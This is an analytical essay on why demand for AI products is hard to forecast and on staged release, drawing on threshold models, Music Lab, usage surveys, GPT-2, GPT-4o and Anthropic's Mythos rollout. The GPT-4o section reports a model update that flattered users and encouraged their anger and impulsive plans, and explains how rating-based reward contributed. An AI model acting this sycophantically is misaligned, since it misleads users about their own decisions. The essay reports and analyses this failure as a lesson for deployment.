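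One explanation is that free things make people happy. In another experiment, people rated offers by picking one of five faces, from very unhappy to very happy, and the free Kiss scored highest by far, according to The Decision Lab's *The Impact Of FREE On Consumer Decision-Making*. The effect disappeared when the researchers made people analyze their options carefully. An undated seminar abstract, *The Zero Price Effect(s)*, adds that free offers seem less trustworthy and that many people turn them down.

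A developer that has only ever charged for its product can easily miss this effect. It may know how many customers it gained by cutting a price from $40 to $20, but it can infer little from that about the final cut to zero. AOL, for example, could not tell from its 20-hour plan what members would do once extra hours were free.

Perplexity's offer in India also fits the idea that free products have a special appeal, but a discount from ₹17,000 to nothing would attract many people even without it. To separate the two explanations, Airtel would have had to charge some customers a token price, perhaps ₹10. The result would still be hard to interpret, because the small nuisance of getting out a card or opening a payment app could put people off as much as the price does.

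The chocolate experiments probably apply better to consumer apps than to tools for work. Someone downloading a free chatbot has little reason to analyze the decision, but a company choosing software for its engineers usually does. This may partly explain why Claude Code grew so fast without being free.

### How one person can stop a cascade

Even a developer who corrected all of these errors would face some uncertainty, because people copy each other. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, used an imaginary crowd that might riot to show how much this copying can matter. The model applies equally well to a new app.

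Imagine an office of 100 people. Each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must already be using an app before that person will start. One person has a threshold of 0, another 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts alone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which makes two users, so the person with threshold 2 joins as well. This continues until all 100 people use the app.

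If someone with a threshold of 2 replaced the person whose threshold is 1, the first person would still start using the app, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two users. Nobody else would join, and the app would end up with one user instead of 100. Survey results from the two offices would be almost identical, since the average threshold is 49.5 in one and 49.51 in the other.

In general, if r(t) is the share of people using the app at step t, then:

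r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or less. Adoption stops at the share r where F(r) = r, meaning everyone whose threshold has been reached has already joined.

The outcome is also fragile when thresholds are less neatly spaced. Granovetter gave 100 people thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds are spread. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the final number of participants gradually rises to six. Just past that point, it jumps to almost 100. A developer could therefore know the average threshold exactly and still be unable to predict whether a few people or almost everyone will adopt a release.

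Small trials are especially unreliable in this model. Suppose 1% of a large population has each threshold from 0% to 99%, and a company picks 100 of these people at random. There is a 37% chance that the group contains nobody willing to start alone, and a 14% chance that it contains exactly one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1%. About half of such groups therefore end up with at most one user. A lukewarm response to ChatGPT in a trial of 50 people is thus weak evidence of how millions would respond.

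The model exaggerates how easily a real cascade would stop, because it assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, made people's behavior slightly random and let them quit as well as join. The chance that someone is active is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

T is the person's threshold and L is the number of active people, both as percentages of the group. The larger m is, the more strictly people follow their thresholds. If m is 0.2, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one active person still has a 45% chance of joining. The office has two such people, so there is a 70% chance that at least one of them joins at the next step. Others with higher thresholds may join too, so one missing person no longer prevents everyone with a higher threshold from joining.

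Adding a small amount of randomness to people's behavior removed most of the unpredictability in Granovetter's model, especially in larger groups. It could also start cascades that had seemed impossible because too few people were willing to go first. For a product open to hundreds of millions of people, one missing person is therefore less of a problem than not knowing how thresholds vary, meaning how many others must adopt the product before each person will. Near a tipping point, the developer would need to know this more precisely than any survey could show.

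ChatGPT and DeepSeek's app both seem to have spread through cascades, since people posted what they had seen and others came to try it. But nobody measured these people's thresholds, meaning how many others had to be using the product before they would try it, and use can also rise fast when many people act independently on the same news. Surveying new users about how many people they knew who already used the product would help distinguish the two explanations.

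### Eight versions of the same market

ChatGPT launched only once, so we can't see how often it would have succeeded with different first users. Salganik, Dodds and Watts got around this problem by running the same market several times (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers.

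Participants could listen to songs, rate them and download them. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the others at random among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each world. The researchers used a song's popularity among people who couldn't see download counts as a measure of its quality.

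The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the website showed the songs in a grid in random order, and people in the eight worlds also saw the download count beside each song. The second time, those people saw a single list with the most downloaded song at the top.

In both experiments, popular songs had a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than they did among people who chose independently. Popularity was also harder to predict, because the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were stronger with the ranked list. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any result.

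Salganik and colleagues suggest that experts often fail to pick hits because people copy each other, so what succeeds in a market doesn't simply reflect the sum of individual tastes. Experts may understand those tastes perfectly well and still predict wrongly. A later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the popularity ranking of songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

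An app store's chart works much like Music Lab's ranked list. DeepSeek's app was already climbing before it reached first place, where many more people saw it. With a slightly slower start in January 2025, it might have reached only tenth place and received much less attention. The Music Lab researchers point out that advertising and the press probably make social influence stronger in real markets than it was on their website.

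However, Music Lab shows how unpredictable a song's market share is, while a developer often wants to know the size of the whole market. Demand for some easy-to-use chatbot may have been quite predictable in 2022, even if it was partly luck that OpenAI's was the one to take off. The songs also competed on fairly equal terms. If ChatGPT was much better than the other free chatbots, it was more like one of the best songs, which rarely failed.

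### Predicting a cascade before and after it starts

Social networks provide far more data on cascades than product launches do. Martin and colleagues tried to predict how often people would share a link on Twitter, using 852 million tweets from February 2015. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the final week.

| What the model knew before the tweet spread | R² |
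|---|---|
| The link's content and its past success | well below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the person tweeting, such as number of followers | nearly 0.2 |
| The person's facts, plus how often people had shared their earlier tweets | 0.42 |
| The same, for tweets with complete data | up to 0.48 |

The person's past success alone predicted the outcome almost as well as all the other factors combined. Even the best model explained less than half of the variation.

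Better data might explain some of the rest, so the researchers simulated cascades in an artificial network of 7 million people, where they knew everything in advance. When every item was equally contagious, a perfect forecaster could reach an R² of about 0.93. R² fell to 0.60 when contagiousness varied by just 15% around an average typical of Twitter, because the most contagious items had the most variable results. Errors in estimating contagiousness also lowered R². In one set of simulations, increasing the typical error from 20% to 30% reduced it from 0.8 to less than 0.6.

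Forecasts improve a great deal once a cascade has begun. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) studied 150,572 Facebook photos that people had shared at least five times. Their method used the first five shares to predict whether a photo would reach ten, and was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The speed of those early shares was the most useful information, giving 78% accuracy by itself, while the photo's content gave only 56%.

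The researchers also compared copies of the same photo that different people had posted. The copies varied enormously in popularity, as the songs in Music Lab did. But with some early data on each of ten copies, the method picked the most popular one 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. A cascade can therefore be very hard to predict before it starts and fairly predictable soon afterwards. Predictions kept improving as more shares came in, without levelling off.

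These percentages don't carry over to AI products, because sharing a photo takes a second, whereas adopting an assistant may mean changing how one works. The finding about past success might still apply. After 2022, OpenAI had an enormous audience for anything it released, which should have made its later launches easier to forecast. Yet it underestimated demand for the image generator and overestimated demand for Instant Checkout, so audience size evidently wasn't enough to predict demand.

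Developers also can't blame every bad forecast on luck. Even when demand depends mostly on luck, they can avoid overconfidence by forecasting a wide range of outcomes. OpenAI's staff may have had no way of knowing that a million people would try ChatGPT in its first week, but they could have known that it was possible.

### Whether the forecasts were sincere

Developers may also have expected more users than they admitted. A modest forecast makes any success look better, and a surprise makes a good story. OpenAI also had reasons for caution, such as fear of a regulatory backlash. AOL had an even stronger motive to say it had underestimated demand once attorneys general were threatening to sue, because the alternative was admitting it had knowingly sold a service it couldn't provide.

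A company's actions before a launch are more reliable evidence of the demand it expected than its statements, but they can also mislead. A company that runs out of servers has not necessarily made a bad forecast. If each idle server costs it three times as much as each server it lacks, it should build only enough capacity to have a 25% chance of meeting all the demand, and it will run short in three launches out of four. A free research preview brings in no revenue, so turning visitors away costs little at first. ChatGPT's crash on its first day is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI was surprised than it seems.

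AOL is a clearer case of misjudged demand. It was charging its members and had to offer them refunds, so running short of capacity was expensive. The capacity it added beforehand is also consistent with AOL really expecting use to rise by only 50%.

The best evidence that OpenAI underestimated demand for ChatGPT is the bets its staff made, because employees guessing among themselves had no public to impress. However, we know about the bets only from people who described them afterwards, when the size of the surprise was already part of the story told about the company. The revenue forecasts, which also proved far too low, don't have this problem because Reuters reported them within weeks of the launch. A company raising money also has every reason to show investors the highest figures it can defend.

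## Forecasting how many people a release will reach

Luck limits how well anyone can predict a cascade, but a developer still has to decide how many servers and safety staff to have ready on launch day. The number of users is only part of exposure, which also depends on how often people use the system and what they use it for. For one kind of use, weekly exposure is:

E = N × f × s

N is the number of people who use the system that week, f is the average number of conversations each of them has, and s is the share of conversations of the kind in question. Suppose a chatbot has a million weekly users who have two conversations each, and 1% of the conversations are about medicines. That makes 20,000 conversations about medicines a week. A chatbot with only 100,000 weekly users would have just as many if they had five conversations each and 4% were about medicines.

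Frequency can also rise without many new users, as it did at AOL. According to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), the average Gemini user spent about 11 minutes a day in the app in November 2025, roughly 120% more than in March. ChatGPT users spent 17 minutes, up only 6%.

### Why a capability forecast is not enough

A forecast of capability gives none of these three numbers. Economists have scored occupations by how much of the work AI could affect, but these "exposure scores" don't measure how many people use it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared several sets of scores with actual use. They showed American workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which they did and which they used AI for.

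Scores predicting AI use explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, depending on the set of scores. Most of the scores predate ChatGPT, which may account for some of the weaker results. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores predicted, possibly because of privacy rules or modest technical skills, while people with a lot of freedom in their work used it more. Adoption also varied among workers who did the same task, and no task had an adoption rate above 70%.

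Benchmarks are also limited as a guide to how many people will use a model, because many test things that most people never ask for. In Epoch AI's poll of Americans, 58% of AI users had used AI to look up information in the past week, and only 18% had used it for technical tasks. But models that do well on hard technical tests also tend to be good at finding information, so ordinary users may still benefit.

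Forecasters can predict capabilities accurately and still misjudge demand. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who took a forecasting survey in 2025 were about right on benchmarks but underestimated revenue growth. The leading AI companies' combined revenue was about twice what respondents had predicted, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Revenue is a poor proxy for the number of users, but it reflects demand.

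### What surveys and usage logs measure

Several American surveys track adoption, and their results differ widely. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) covers businesses, while The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* summarizes a quarterly survey of workers run by Bick, Blandin and Deming.

| What the survey measures | Share | Period |
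|---|---|---|
| Businesses that use AI | 17% to 20% | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 39.2% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Work hours in which people used generative AI | 6.3% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Work hours saved | 2.2% | Second quarter of 2026 |

The share of businesses using AI is lower than the share of workers using it partly because a shop with three employees counts as much as a company with 3,000. Of firms with at least 250 employees, 37% used AI. Many people also use AI at work that their employer doesn't provide. In Epoch AI's poll, 36% of recent AI users had used it for work, but only about 18% said their job gave them access to a chatbot.

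Changing a survey question can raise measured AI adoption more than months of real growth. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". It then changed the question to cover any business function, and the measured share rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*. Anyone who saw only the graph could mistake this for a jump in adoption.

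AI companies can see what people type, so they don't have to rely on users' memories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all published studies that sort conversations into work tasks. Bick and colleagues compared these studies with their own survey and found that results from the four sources differed substantially, with every pairwise correlation below 0.4. One reason is that the companies usually don't know a user's occupation. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations went into a category for editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers have jobs that list it as a task. A lawyer editing a contract would probably describe the task as drafting legal documents. Conversation logs also leave out people who don't use the product, so they can't show what share of an occupation has adopted it.

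Global figures are rougher. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) cites Microsoft's estimate that 16.3% of the world's population, or about 1.3 billion people, used generative AI in the second half of 2025. It also cites a Eurostat figure of 32.7% for European Union residents aged 16 to 74. Company totals can include people who hardly meant to use AI. Meta has put its assistant into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and Epoch AI warns that some of the billion monthly users reported for it may have opened it once by accident.

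### How accurate adoption forecasts have been

Businesses predicting their own use of AI have the best record. The Census Bureau asks them whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% said yes, and by the end of June about 9% were using it, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The Economic Innovation Group found that businesses had also anticipated that year's faster growth. Their earlier predictions were less accurate. According to TechInformed's summary of a government study, businesses' answers in the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%.

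Software sales to companies are relatively easy to forecast, because a company that plans to buy software usually knows about it. Demand for a free app is harder to forecast, because the developer must predict the behavior of people who haven't heard of the app yet.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 specialists from industry, universities and policy organizations. The median expert predicted that people would use generative AI in 18% of American work hours by 2030. A quarter of the experts predicted 9% or less, and another quarter predicted 30% or more.

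The expert panel's answers for 2025 show how a bad starting figure can spoil a forecast. The organizers told the panel that AI currently assisted 2% of US work hours, based on an early version of Bick and colleagues' research. A later version estimated 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast for 2025 was 4%, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction-market page that quotes the panel. The experts therefore thought they were predicting that the share would double, when it had probably reached that level already.

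The 2030 forecast still looks reasonable. The share was 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. If it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a year as it has since November 2024, it will be about 13% at the end of 2030. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will be about 24%.

Simple extrapolation like this is hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* examines 38 predictions from 2022, on subjects such as AI benchmarks and clean energy. Individual experts and forecasters with excellent past records did no better than assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

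None of these questions was about adoption, and many concerned things that change slowly. A developer forecasting ChatGPT's total users next quarter should probably start from the trend. But a new product has no trend yet, and a jump in adoption is by definition a departure from the trend.

### A forecast with a long upper tail

Suppose a developer's median forecast for a new chatbot is 100,000 users in the first week, so it thinks a higher number is as likely as a lower one. The actual number will be roughly the number of people who hear about the chatbot, times the share who try it, times a factor for the friends they bring along. Errors in estimating these quantities also multiply, so a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number of users follows a bell curve, is a reasonable way to describe the uncertainty.

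Let one standard deviation be a factor of ten. There is then about a two-thirds chance that the chatbot gets between 10,000 and 1 million users. The chance that it passes 1 million is about 16%, which is the chance that anything on a bell curve is more than one standard deviation above the middle. The mean is:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Here σ is the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.303, so the mean is about 14 times the median, or 1.4 million users.

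The factor of ten is only an illustration. The six dated forecasts from the earlier cases had a typical error of about a factor of 3.4, and the only one about the launch of a new product was wrong by more than a factor of ten, but six are too few to settle the question. The result depends heavily on this choice:

| One standard deviation | Chance of passing 1 million | Mean | Level with a 5% chance of being exceeded |
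|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 1.8% | 180,000 | 610,000 |
| Factor of 5 | 7.6% | 370,000 | 1.4 million |
| Factor of 10 | 16% | 1.4 million | 4.4 million |

If harm is proportional to the number of users, expected harm depends on the mean number of users, not the median. In the last row, about 90% of the mean comes from the 16% of outcomes above 1 million users. A developer that prepares only for 100,000 users is therefore unprepared for the launches that account for most of the expected harm. This result doesn't depend on the implausibly large numbers that a lognormal distribution allows. Even if no launch could reach more than 100 million people in a week, the mean would still be 1.2 million.

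As with servers, how far into the upper tail to plan for safety staff depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A missed emergency is usually much worse than an idle hour. If having too few staff is nine times as bad per user as having too many, the developer should prepare for the number of users that the release has only a 10% chance of exceeding. That would be about 1.9 million users, 19 times the median forecast.

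### Rare harms among hundreds of millions of users

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what percentage of users showed signs of a mental health crisis, but didn't give the number of people. Raicu notes in *About chatbot psychosis* that Altman had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. Multiplying the percentages by that total gives the number of people, as in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The last column applies the same percentages to the invented chatbot.

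| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Among 800 million | Among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 70 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 150 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 150 |

The three rows shouldn't be added together, because some people showed more than one sign. OpenAI also warned that its estimates could change significantly, and that finding rare cases means accepting some false alarms. If its method wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms.

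The figures also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of these users would have been in distress without it, and some may have received good advice. OpenAI estimated that a recent update to its model had made unsatisfactory replies 65% to 80% less common in these areas. A lower failure rate can offset only so much growth in users. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by the end of September 2026. If the share of users in crisis stayed the same, OpenAI would have had to cut the rate of bad replies by a third since October 2025 to keep the number of bad replies constant.

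A small trial will probably miss problems this rare. Even if OpenAI's 50 testers in 2022 had been typical of its later users, the chance that any of them would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week would have been only about 3%. A trial would need about 4,300 people for a 95% chance of including at least one person with these signs. It would need far more to show how well the model responds to such people, which is why OpenAI also tests its models on deliberately difficult conversations before release.

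### Making better forecasts

A developer can start by asking its staff for ranges instead of single numbers. Murphy and colleagues asked most of their expert panelists for a low, a middle and a high estimate. For work hours, differences between the panelists accounted for 47% of the variation, and each panelist's own uncertainty accounted for the other 53%. A company that looks only at how much its employees' best guesses differ would miss how uncertain each employee is.

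The median of several forecasts gives a good single best guess, but it discards unusual opinions, including that of the one OpenAI employee who suggested a million users for ChatGPT. Averaging each person's full range of estimates would keep those opinions.

Past launches can help show how wide the forecast range should be, if the list includes failures. A developer that studies ten free apps that each gained a million users in a week may conclude that free apps spread quickly. If another 190 similar apps gained few users, only 5% of such apps spread that quickly. The products on the list also have to resemble the new one. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* extrapolated from earlier technologies and got a typical adoption time of around ten years. ChatGPT took just under two years to reach weekly use by 10% of Americans, and about six more months to reach 30%. Many older technologies were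 probably a poor comparison because ChatGPT ran on phones and computers that people already owned.

Trials with ordinary people can improve some parts of the forecast much more than others. Suppose a developer's estimates could be wrong by a factor of 8 for how many people will hear about its chatbot, 2.5 for the share of them who will try it, and 1.5 for how many friends they will bring. If these errors are independent, the combined error is about a factor of 10. A perfect trial could remove the last two errors, but the forecast would still be uncertain by a factor of 8 because publicity happens outside the trial.

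Usage in the first days after launch provides much better information. Suppose that in similar launches, first-week users have been about five times first-day users, give or take a factor of two. If 200,000 people use the invented chatbot on its first day, the estimate for the first week is a million. Combining that estimate with the original forecast, and giving more weight to the more precise of the two, produces a new median of about 830,000 and raises the chance of passing a million from 16% to 39%. If only 20,000 people use it on the first day, the chance falls almost to zero. In both cases, one day of data reduces the uncertainty from a factor of ten to about a factor of two.

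Such data is less useful for predicting whether people will keep using a product, as Sora's launch showed. In the Bass model, it is also less useful for predicting how many people will eventually adopt the product. A developer should therefore update its forecasts of new users and retention separately.

### Trying a tool and depending on it

A correct forecast of how many people will try a product may be of little use in predicting its effect on the economy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's economic effects will unfold over decades. Organizations have to learn where a new tool is reliable and reorganize their work around it, and in fields such as medicine they also have to satisfy regulators. The essay compares AI to electricity, which did little for factories until their owners redesigned them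 around electric motors.

Economists had found a similar pattern in earlier technologies. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that use of a new technology often spreads gradually within a company after the company first adopts it.

The American work surveys support this view. If the 39.2% of workers who had used AI in the past week accounted for all the hours of AI use, they used it for about 16% of their work time, or six and a half hours of a 40-hour week. They saved a little over two hours. Most of the growth in AI-assisted hours since 2024 seems to have come from more people using AI rather than from each person using it more.

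Some companies are moving faster. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, several of whom work for OpenAI, found that the amount of text ChatGPT produced for its large business customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among customers who had joined by June 2025, it grew almost fourfold. But these companies had chosen to pay for ChatGPT, and tended to be large and spend heavily on research. The growth in text also doesn't show that they finished more work.

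People may use AI for more tasks as they gain experience with it. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users applied AI to more tasks, and that people whose jobs included a task well suited to AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks too. Once someone has learned the tool, trying it on something new takes little effort.

People can use AI often without depending on it. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every evening could go back to a cookbook, but a company that has dismissed its translators could not easily replace an AI translation system that stopped working. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* comes closer to measuring dependence. Workers kept about two-thirds of AI's output with minor edits or none, but Epoch AI concluded that they usually couldn't rely on AI to do a job by itself. Asking people what they did during an outage would measure dependence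 more directly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is persuasive for productivity, but it gives little reassurance about harms that can occur without any reorganization of work. One bad answer can hurt someone in a crisis the first time they use a chatbot. People can also become emotionally dependent on a chatbot without waiting for an employer or a regulator to act. Murphy and colleagues estimated that 6% of adults used AI at least once a day for companionship or emotional support in 2025, and the median expert in their study expected 15% to do so by 2030.

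## Staged release when demand is unpredictable

A developer that can't predict how many people will want a system can still limit how many get it at first. In a staged release, the developer gives access to larger and larger groups and looks for problems before each expansion. Problems should then surface while few people can be hurt, and everyone else should have time to adjust. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment and names it as part of the basis for its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for releasing its most advanced models (OpenAI, 2025). Altman used the same reasoning when he explained that OpenAI launched ChatGPT before GPT-4 because releasing both at once would have startled people.

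### GPT-2 and the difference between release and access

OpenAI used staged release in 2019 for GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or fill social media with abuse. It had trained the model in four sizes and released them from smallest to largest: 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

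Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that larger versions of GPT-2 tended to write more reliably, so OpenAI could use what it learned from each size to decide about releasing the next. Four universities studied the model, including how extremists might use it and whether software could detect its text. OpenAI also monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse, but they seemed to have little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May.

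The lack of visible misuse doesn't show that the delay prevented any. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, and OpenAI admitted that it would have had trouble detecting misuse by governments. Students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI released its largest one, so OpenAI only partly controlled when a model like it became available.

GPT-2's staged release limited how capable a model the public could use, not how many people could use it. Anyone could download the sizes already released, although using them took some programming skill. Solaiman and colleagues warned that an easy interface could let unskilled people misuse such models, and that it was hard to predict when this would happen. Three years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had an easy interface and a much stronger model.

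Irene Solaiman, who led the GPT-2 report, later described six levels of release in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). From least to most open, they are: keeping a system inside the company, gradual release, a hosted service, an API, downloadable weights and full openness. A developer can lose control of this progression if the weights leak. Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

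These levels describe what a developer makes available, but not how easily people can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calls this ease of use "access" and divides it into three parts. Resourcing covers the computing power and money a user needs, technical usability covers interfaces and skills, and utility covers features such as the languages a model handles. For example, anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but the chips to run it cost at least $200,000. A closed model with a free chat page can reach far more people.

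### What a small test can miss

A developer that defines its release stages by model version may not review a change of interface or price. GPT-3.5 had been available through an API for almost a year before ChatGPT, so by version it was already near the end of the process. Perplexity's free year in India involved no new model, and an independent programmer built OpenClaw using other companies' models. A developer could cover cases like ChatGPT and the Perplexity offer by treating a new interface or a free offer as a new stage. It could deal with cases like OpenClaw only by setting conditions on how customers use its API.

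Small tests also miss rare harms. Suppose a harm occurs in a share p of uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that n uses include no harm at all is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, this has to equal 0.05, which gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If the harm occurs once in a million uses, the test needs about three million uses. OpenAI's 50 testers in 2022 would have needed more than eight years to reach that number at 20 conversations a day each. After ChatGPT's public launch, users could reach it in 14 hours, based on the lower estimate of five million visits a day in January 2023. If reviewers recognize only one case of harm in ten, the test needs 30 million uses.

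The same formula gives the risk that remains after a test that finds no harm. After n uses without harm, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. If the next stage has k times as many uses, it could still produce up to about 3k harmful cases. A tenfold expansion could produce about 30. Going from 50 testers to a million users is a 20,000-fold expansion and could produce about 60,000, if each user has as many conversations as each tester did. Because the possible harm grows with the size of the expansion, a developer should limit the jump between stages as well as the size of the first stage.

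### The GPT-4o update

A test can also measure the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made its model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward during training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

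Before launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, which gave the update to a small share of users and compared their ratings and behavior with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results than to the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision. A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because it would only have measured more precisely how much people liked a model that flattered them.

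OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. It watched the results for two days and concluded on Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI responded quickly, but it did most of its monitoring after the update had reached everyone. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If OpenAI had stopped at 1% of users and watched for the same two days, no more than about 5 million people would have received the update. That group might have been large enough to reveal the problem, since user feedback was among the signals that led OpenAI to act.

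OpenAI had considered the change so minor that it didn't announce it. It also hadn't fully recognized how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier. A fault in the answers could now affect how someone treated their family, when before it might have spoiled only a few answers about travel plans. OpenAI promised to let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to let volunteers try some updates early. Volunteers may spot problems well, but their reports won't show how common those problems are among ordinary users.

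Withdrawing this GPT-4o update was fairly easy because the old version had been gone for only a few days. Retiring GPT-4o that August was harder because users wanted it back. A developer that publishes a model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, can't withdraw them. It can ask websites to stop offering the files, but people who have already downloaded them can keep using them without any monitoring.

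### Mythos and OpenAI's stage reviews

Anthropic was much more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, 2026. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. In the system card, a published account of the model's abilities and tests, Anthropic said it was not offering the model to the general public because of the large increase in capabilities.

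Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave access to the Claude Mythos preview to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It aimed to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic later invited about 150 more organizations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

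The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the restricted release of Mythos to GPT-2's release. The fears about GPT-2 were mostly speculative, whereas Anthropic already had evidence that Mythos could find serious flaws and didn't need millions of uses to discover the danger. It still needed working safeguards and time for other people to prepare. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quoted Anthropic's plan to try new safeguards on one of its less capable Opus models before a wider release.

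On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company blocked Fable's answers in certain high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity and usually had Opus 4.8 answer instead. At least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable. Anthropic expected the filters to block some harmless requests at first. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), only vetted partners got Mythos 5, and Anthropic had no clear timeline for admitting more.

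Anthropic's stages therefore depended on who the users were and what they asked for. But the last step still expanded access from about 200 organizations to anyone with an account. The GPT-4o case suggests that such an expansion can reveal problems that earlier users had no reason to encounter.

Restricting access by identity also requires knowing who the users are. On June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had barred the company from giving the models to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic presumably couldn't separate these people from its other users quickly enough. The shutdown shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model almost at once, although few customers could have come to depend on Fable in three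 days.

OpenAI described its own stages in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. A model moves from research to use by staff and then to public release, and before each move OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarizes what changes at each stage:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
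| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees, for ordinary work | Training the model to behave as intended, automatic filters, monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organizations | The same training and filters, plus investigations after misuse |

Staff use already increases risk a lot, because the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Staff use can also reveal problems that tests miss. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that when a limited group of employees used a model trained for long tasks, they encountered new kinds of failures that the company's existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new evaluations. This is good evidence that a small trial can work when failures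 are common enough for a few people to encounter them.

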